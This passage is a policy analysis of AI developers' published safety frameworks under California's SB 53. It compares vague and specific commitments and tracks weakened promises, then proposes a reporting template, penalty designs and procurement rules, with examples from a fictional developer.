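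### General and specific answers to the same question

The frameworks contain both specific writing and boilerplate, often on the same subject. The table pairs passages from Stelling and colleagues with topics that SB 53 now requires frameworks to cover.

| Topic in SB 53 | General version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | OpenAI sets one at AI research moving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
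| Use of third parties | G42 seeks outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate" | Anthropic has an outside review of its compliance about once a year |
| Security of model weights | xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards" | Amazon names its encryption standards in nearly three pages on security |
| Internal governance | Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" | G42 lists the four posts on its AI governance board |

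Any of the phrases in the middle column could appear unchanged in another company's framework. They might also satisfy the wording of SB 53, since each describes an approach of some kind, though a court or the Attorney General could read the statute more strictly.

Every company was specific in some places and vague in others. xAI wrote almost nothing about security, but it listed five concrete steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI, the most detailed account of its kind in any framework. G42 promised annual external audits but made seeking expert advice optional.

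Vague language was especially common in promises that could be expensive to keep. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI has a safety advisory group, but its leaders can make decisions without it.

Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it might not apply if a rival's model were equally dangerous. In the version of its framework that SaferAI graded, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a similar model without them. If several companies did this, each could lower its standards because the others had.

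### Promises that became weaker

Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some promises without clearly explaining why.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI on outside testing | It would have outsiders test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI on law enforcement | It would notify the authorities "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
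| Google DeepMind on AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold based on 2020–2024 rates, with doubling as an example | A threshold based on "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind on its safety arguments | Testing and new threat models "will" lead to updates | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind on oversight | It named three internal councils | It referred to an "appropriate governance function" |

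xAI's earlier framework was a draft, so comparing it with the final version doesn't quite show drift. The company seems to have removed its firmest promises before adopting the document. The final version also left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Google DeepMind's revision is a clearer case of drift, since the company had already adopted the earlier version. But Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered the framework's scores, so we can't tell from their comparison whether it became worse overall. OpenAI also dropped a promise, made in an early version of its framework, of a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of risk.

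Anthropic made a larger change in version 3 of its policy, which removed its promise to pause development even if other companies did not. Unlike the other revisions, this one came with a long public explanation, so readers can tell that the company weakened the promise on purpose, even if they disagree with its reasons.

### What outside readers can establish

Specific promises let outsiders tell when a company breaks them. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, so when it released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), readers could see that it had not shared them. They could not have known this was a broken promise if xAI had promised only to be "appropriately transparent".

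But a framework can't show whether the company's safeguards work. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. A company could also have better safeguards than it describes. SaferAI could not tell from published documents whether either was the case.

Outside reviews could help, but most companies had promised little outside review. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic limited its annual compliance review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer would check only whether the company had followed its own process.

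### Why some developers publish two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, but kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has also had both a published compliance framework and a voluntary one since May 2026. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than its compliance framework.

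SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary safety policy. If a company designated an ambitious voluntary policy as its legal framework, breaking any promise in it could lead to a penalty. With two documents, the company can limit its legal commitments to what the statute requires and put its more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy. It can also revise that policy without publishing a justification within 30 days.

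Companies may also have less worrying reasons for keeping two documents. A document that follows the statute's ten topics is easier for officials to check, and a company may want its own policy to cover risks that the law doesn't mention. Having two documents might also keep the voluntary one specific, if lawyers would otherwise have removed its firmest promises. The voluntary document isn't entirely outside the law either, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. These explanations are inferred from the law, not from reasons companies have given.

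### The case for flexibility

Developers have some good reasons to avoid fixed commitments. They are writing about capabilities that don't exist yet, and a threshold that seems sensible this year may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A rigid rule could then make a company focus on a minor risk or misjudge a serious one.

Some companies were open about this uncertainty. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Cohere excluded the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, saying that research on it was still immature. Others may think this is a poor reason to exclude a potentially catastrophic risk, but it is specific enough to dispute.

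The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could also put a careful company at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's clause about lowering its safeguards reflects the same worry, though the company also promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

Some independent researchers also favour flexibility, at least for now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that SB 53 leaves the design of safety practices to developers because they have much of the expertise, and that governments can then use the evidence developers disclose to write better rules. The report treats how detailed frameworks should be as a choice California still has to make. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues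 that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

These arguments support letting companies change their commitments, but they give less support to vague wording, because a company can state a definite threshold today, change it later and explain why. Vague frameworks also defeat the purpose of SB 53 if that purpose is to collect evidence, since officials can learn little from a company that doesn't say what it does. The worry about competitors is harder to answer, because a precise promise can put a company at a disadvantage if others don't make it.

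### Drift, a generic start or an immature science

SaferAI's scores can roughly separate weaknesses caused by immature science from those caused by generic drafting. If at least one company has written a good answer, the others can't easily blame the science for a poor one. The table splits the gap between the median and a perfect score into the part companies could close by copying the best answers and the part no company has closed.

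| Percentage points | Median score | Gained by copying the best answers | Missing even from the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Treatment | 21 | 33 | 46 |
| Identification | 16 | 31 | 53 |
| Analysis | 17 | 22 | 61 |
| Overall | 18 | 36 | 46 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted good governance practices that already exist, while good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. The scores for safeguards fit this explanation. The best framework scored 74% on protecting models from theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but 40% on preventing misuse. The median score on preventing loss of control over AI, which remains an open research problem, was 6%.

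The middle column probably overstates what companies could easily do. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, which favours answers that the graders happened to mark generously. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer also came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

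Even so, some omissions look more like choices, because a company doesn't need new science to name the committee that approves a release or say how often it will test its models. Anthropic and Naver gave a testing schedule, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this. Google DeepMind named its oversight councils but later removed the names.

There is therefore stronger evidence that the frameworks started out generic than that they drifted toward boilerplate, as was true of AI warnings in British annual reports. Parts of one framework have clearly begun to drift, but most of the twelve have no graded earlier versions for comparison. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes, which should make later drift easier to spot, unless they justify their revisions in language as general as the text they are replacing.

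## How could a required AI safety framework be kept informative?

Developers would probably write more informative frameworks if a rule required particular facts and let someone reject a document that lacked them. Such a rule would not by itself make developers promise more, and it might lead them to promise less. These conclusions, like the example clauses and template that follow, are inferences from older kinds of corporate reporting, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

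### Three clauses, each written twice

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield must explain how it would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Generic version | Specific version | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "We will strengthen our safeguards if a model poses a heightened risk of biological misuse." | "A model crosses our biology threshold if the top of its 95% margin of error reaches 60% on our 100-question virology test, with its safeguards switched off. Virologists average 40%. We run the test before release and every three months afterwards." | Has the latest model crossed the threshold, and if not, how close is it? |
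| Safeguard | "We maintain appropriate protections against misuse and test them regularly." | "If a model has crossed the threshold, ten outside testers will each spend 40 hours trying to make it answer 50 forbidden questions. We will release it only if they get useful answers to two or fewer, and we will publish the number." | How often did the safeguards fail, and did Larkfield release the model anyway? |
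| Response | "If necessary, we may consider pausing deployment." | "If a released model crosses the threshold, our chief safety officer will cut off outside access within 24 hours. Access will resume only after the model passes the safeguard test and the board's risk committee votes to restore it. We will publish the dates and the vote within ten days." | Did Larkfield stop when it had promised to, and who decided to resume? |

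The threshold needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a number. Suppose a model answers 55 of the 100 questions correctly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

This gives a margin of about 10 percentage points, so the model's true ability on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Under Larkfield's rule, the model has crossed the threshold. With 400 questions, the margin would be about 5 points, the top of the range would be just under 60%, and the model would stay below the threshold. The rule therefore gives Larkfield a reason to run a more precise test, which a rule based on the raw score would not.

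The safeguard clause uses the number of dangerous answers that got through, which an overall accuracy figure could hide, as it did in the EU platforms' reports. The clause also sets the pass mark in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them beforehand. They recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. If a model reaches a set level of danger, its safeguards must reach a set level of protection, and if they can't, the developer pauses.

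The response clause sets deadlines that Larkfield can miss. If a test on 3 March shows that a released model has crossed the threshold, and a journalist finds customers still using it on 10 March, Larkfield has probably broken a promise that the generic version does not contain.

Specific clauses can still be bad ones. Larkfield might have chosen 60% because its models score far below that, or picked forbidden questions that are easy to block. But a virologist could explain why 60% is too high, while "heightened risk" is too vague to criticize in that way.

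### A short template

A regulator that wanted such answers from every developer could require a form with five fields.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Evidence for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and their tests | Biology: 60% on the virology test, every three months | Companies changed their behaviour when they had to publish emissions and pay gaps by a set method |
| Results for each model | Model 4, 3 March 2027: 48%, with a range of 38–58% | UK modern slavery statements, which could leave results out, were weakest on them |
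| Dated changes, with reasons | 1 June 2027: we extended the test to 400 questions to reduce the margin of error | Investors overlooked revealing changes in 10-Ks, and some AI developers weakened promises without clearly explaining why |
| Departures from the framework | 12 June 2027: we ran the quarterly test nine days late because a grader was ill | Indirect: some companies described cyberattacks as hypothetical after suffering them |
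| Incidents | 20 August 2027: a customer obtained two forbidden answers, and we closed the gap in six hours | Reports of cyberattacks gave investors news, but descriptions of defences apparently did not |

The evidence is best for the first two fields, though it concerns quantities, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, that are much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. The record of changes should at least make drift easier to see. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise.

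The evidence is weakest for the departures field, because none of the older regimes had one. A blank entry could mean that Larkfield kept all its promises or that nobody checked. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, makes a similar criticism of SB 53, expecting officials to learn of broken promises mainly from the press, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would help uncover unreported departures. An auditor could also compare a sample of entries with the company's records.

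Five fixed fields would miss dangers that nobody had thought of when writing the thresholds. This gap matters because most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored close to zero on promises to look for unknown risks. The form could include a yearly question about which new risks the developer had found and how it had looked for them. Some answers would be vague, but the part about search methods at least calls for facts.

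### What existing reporting standards cover

A score of 48% means little to a reader who doesn't know how Larkfield ran the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such results. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies while developing it. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. The table applies them to Larkfield's threshold clause.

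| Group | Examples of what a developer should report | What Larkfield's clause contains |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would show that a model is or isn't dangerous | The 60% threshold |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed | Only the number of questions |
| How testers drew out the model's abilities | The exact version and which safeguards were active | Only the safeguards |
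| The model's performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs | A rule about uncertainty |
| Comparison with people | Who the human experts were and how they performed | Only their average |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, any notable disagreements, and the time allowed for interpreting results before release | Nothing |

Even the specific version of the clause therefore lacks much of what an expert would need to judge the test. A law could fix this by requiring the results field to follow STREAM, or a successor to it, instead of listing 28 criteria in the statute.

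The missing details can change what a result means. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on developers that reported results only for models with safeguards in place. Those models may look safer than they will be once users find ways around the safeguards. In its report on o3, OpenAI included a published biology benchmark that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret such a change only if the developer documents it well.

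The time allowed for interpreting test results is particularly useful to disclose, because it is a single number that a developer can't easily replace with vague language. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could score perfectly for documenting a test that measures the wrong thing. A checklist could also encourage box-ticking, as the British modern slavery registry seems to have done. Having outsiders apply the criteria would be safer, and McCaslin and colleagues designed them partly for that purpose.

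There is little evidence yet on whether the STREAM standard changes what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Those reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison provides only a baseline for judging the standard's effect.

### Where the comparison with other companies breaks down

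Thousands of companies file 10-Ks, but only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks. Averages across so few companies are unreliable, and a single influential framework could become the model for all the others. California will also find it hard to publish an anonymous summary of incidents if readers can guess which developer was involved. But officials could read every framework closely each year and question every developer about it, which would be much harder for SEC staff with 10-Ks.

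Share prices would be a poor test of a safety framework, which could contain important news about public safety that hardly affects profits. Researchers could test readers directly instead. Experts would answer questions like those in the first table before and after reading a framework, and an auditor who had seen the developer's records would mark the answers:

information gained = share correct after reading − share correct before reading

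If experts answered 20% of the questions correctly from general knowledge and 70% after reading the framework, the framework would have raised their score by 50 percentage points. Researchers could repeat the test each year to see whether that gain changes, but they would need new readers, because the old ones would remember last year's answers.

Publishing some details would help people misuse a model. Larkfield could publish its pass mark, its result and the date, and put the forbidden questions and the successful attacks in a confidential annex for officials. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer gives hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement. If even the number of failures would alert attackers to a weakness, the developer could delay publishing the number until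 it had fixed the weakness, subject to a final deadline.

Companies might use the annex to hide embarrassing facts, so the public version should list what each part of the annex covers and why it is secret. SB 53 already requires something like this for redactions. The third party would also need to examine the testing itself. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars, and someone who read only the company's paperwork might not have noticed the manipulation.

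AI testing changes much faster than accounting, and a hard test can become too easy within months. *Trust but Verify* calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, since governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. A law could therefore specify the five fields but allow the tests to change. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise governments to plan for updating the thresholds in their rules and, if necessary, replacing the measures behind them. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to make these changes, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

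When a developer changes its test, it should run at least one model on both versions. Suppose Model 4 scored 48% on Larkfield's old test and Model 5 scores 45% on a harder one. From those two scores alone, a reader might conclude that the newer model is less capable. Larkfield can prevent that mistake by also reporting that Model 5 scored 70% on the old test.

### If specific promises lead to weaker ones

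The hardest problem is that a law such as SB 53 can discourage firm promises, because it punishes developers who break them but sets no minimum for what they must promise. ARI notes that under SB 53 a developer could write, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. A developer could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

The evidence from company reports supports this worry. American judges have been somewhat harder on specific risk warnings than on vague ones, and some AI developers now keep a legal framework separate from their voluntary policy. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for stronger rules, but its claim is consistent with the weakened promises that Stelling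 and colleagues documented.

A specific promise need not be an ambitious one, and different rules encourage each. Suppose Larkfield can choose between three promises about outside testing:

- **Vague:** "We may consult outside experts where appropriate." Larkfield can't break this.
- **Modest:** "Outside experts will test one model a year." Larkfield has a 2% chance of breaking this.
- **Ambitious:** "Outside experts will test every model before release and every three months afterwards." Larkfield has a 30% chance of missing a test.

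To keep the example simple, assume that officials notice every broken promise and that Larkfield pays at most one fine a year.

expected fine = chance of breaking the promise × fine for breaking it + any fine for vagueness

| Expected fine, thousands of dollars | Vague | Modest | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for a broken promise | 0 | 20 | 300 |
| The same, plus $100,000 for a vague answer | 100 | 20 | 300 |
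| As in the second row, but only $50,000 for a broken promise that Larkfield reports promptly | 100 | 1 | 15 |

Under the first rule, Larkfield does best by being vague. A fine for vagueness makes the modest promise cheapest, so readers would learn more, but Larkfield would still commit to little. Under the third rule, the ambitious promise costs only $14,000 more than the modest one, and a small commercial advantage could cover that.

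A penalty for vagueness needs a workable definition of "vague." Officials could count a promise as vague if nothing the developer did could break it. "We may consider pausing" is vague by this test, because the developer could pause or not pause without breaking it. Lawyers would still argue about borderline cases, but a form with boxes for a number, a date and a responsible person would reduce these disputes.

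The lower fine for reported departures could make breaking a promise cheaper than keeping it. If an outside test costs $200,000, Larkfield could save money by skipping it, reporting the lapse and paying the $50,000 fine. The discount would therefore have to shrink with each repeated departure, or apply only to promises beyond a legal minimum.

Minimum content would help, and a law could set it in two ways. It could require particular facts, such as a threshold, a test and a deadline, but let the developer choose them. Or it could set the level of safety itself, for example by requiring outside tests before every release. Requiring facts would stop Larkfield from hiding a lack of ambition, though it would not make the company ambitious. If Larkfield had to write "We do not use outside testers", readers would learn a fact they could compare with its rivals' answers. The threat of liability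 therefore weakens the case for frameworks as a way to make AI safer more than it weakens the case for them as a way to inform people.

A visibly weak safety promise could still do harm if rivals used it as an excuse to weaken their own. A government that wants a certain level of safety will probably have to set that level itself. ARI pointed to a New York bill that would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. In 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had passed laws, ARI wrote that none yet required developers' safety practices to be adequate.

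Companies can also treat a legal minimum as all they need to do. After the SEC required all companies to describe their cyber defences, those that had suffered an attack no longer wrote more than the rest. Officials who set a minimum too early could also write a bad test into the rules, which is a reason to start by requiring companies to report facts.

Lawmakers could also limit how quickly developers can weaken their promises. A developer might have to keep its existing promises for any model already in training and apply weaker ones only to later models. The rule would need an exception for promises that had become pointless or dangerous, and a developer using the exception would have to publish its reasons.

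### What a purchaser can refuse

SEC staff usually question a 10-K after the company has published it, and they can't stop customers from buying the company's products in the meantime. A government buyer can refuse an inadequate document before it pays for anything. If the invitation to bid listed the five fields, officials could return Larkfield's offer if the company left a field blank or filled it with a promise worded so that nothing would count as breaking it.

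A buyer can also reward ambitious promises, which is difficult for a regulator that only imposes fines. In the example above, Larkfield might choose the ambitious promise if it even slightly improved the company's chance of winning a contract. The buyer could then make the promises conditions of payment and run its own tests.

An agency's power as a buyer has limits. Few companies make the most capable models, so an agency that needs one may accept a poor framework. Agencies also often buy AI through resellers, which may not have the developer's test results.

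Governments can also use purchasing power for purposes other than safety. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an order in early 2026 for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute in which the Department of Defense reportedly demanded permission to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". A developer that fears such treatment might write fewer or vaguer limits on how customers may use its models. This is an inference, but it is a reason for governments to list in advance the grounds on which they can refuse to buy.

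### What federal buyers ask for so far

Federal purchasing rules do not yet require a safety framework, but they contain several parts that a requirement could use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells them to request four things when they buy a large language model:

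- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which often covers known risks, safeguards and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report problems

Agencies may also ask for more information, including how a vendor tested for bias and what it found. The rules aim to keep political bias out of the government's AI rather than to prevent catastrophes, but a safety requirement could copy two of their features. OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to "eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. It also tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

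OMB also lets agencies use these documents more broadly when they compare bids, if they announced the relevant criteria in advance. An agency might already be able to give a bidder credit for describing severe risks well, though OMB does not mention this use. The Department of Energy (2026) has since added OMB's rules to its own purchasing guidance. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

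The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven days of any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. The government may run automated tests for safety, among other things, and suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

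These duties resemble the template's fields for changes and departures, except that only the government sees the reports. The contractor also must decide what is material, and companies have used that word loosely when reporting cyberattacks. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, so it is only a partial model for a rule about severe risks.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, highlights another useful part of the clause, which gives the buyer notice that a model is changing, access to the replacement, and the right to test it. In a March draft, GSA proposed 30 days to evaluate a major new version and 15 days for a minor one (Holland & Knight, 2026). A buyer with that much time could check some of a developer's claims instead of relying on its documents.

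The March draft would also have required contractors to provide extensive documentation on request. By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to fix problems before the government ended a contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Any purchasing rule about safety frameworks would probably face similar pressure from industry.

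### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. Each also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

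The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House announced in December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance with the accord |

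*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own standards. The auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines requires publishing the standards or the auditors' findings.

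The roadmaps are the only documents that the companies have agreed to announce by these dates. If a roadmap names each control, its start date and how it will be tested, outsiders can later check whether the company followed it. Developers outside the accord may also copy the first roadmap, as companies copied the earliest Covid-19 disclosures.
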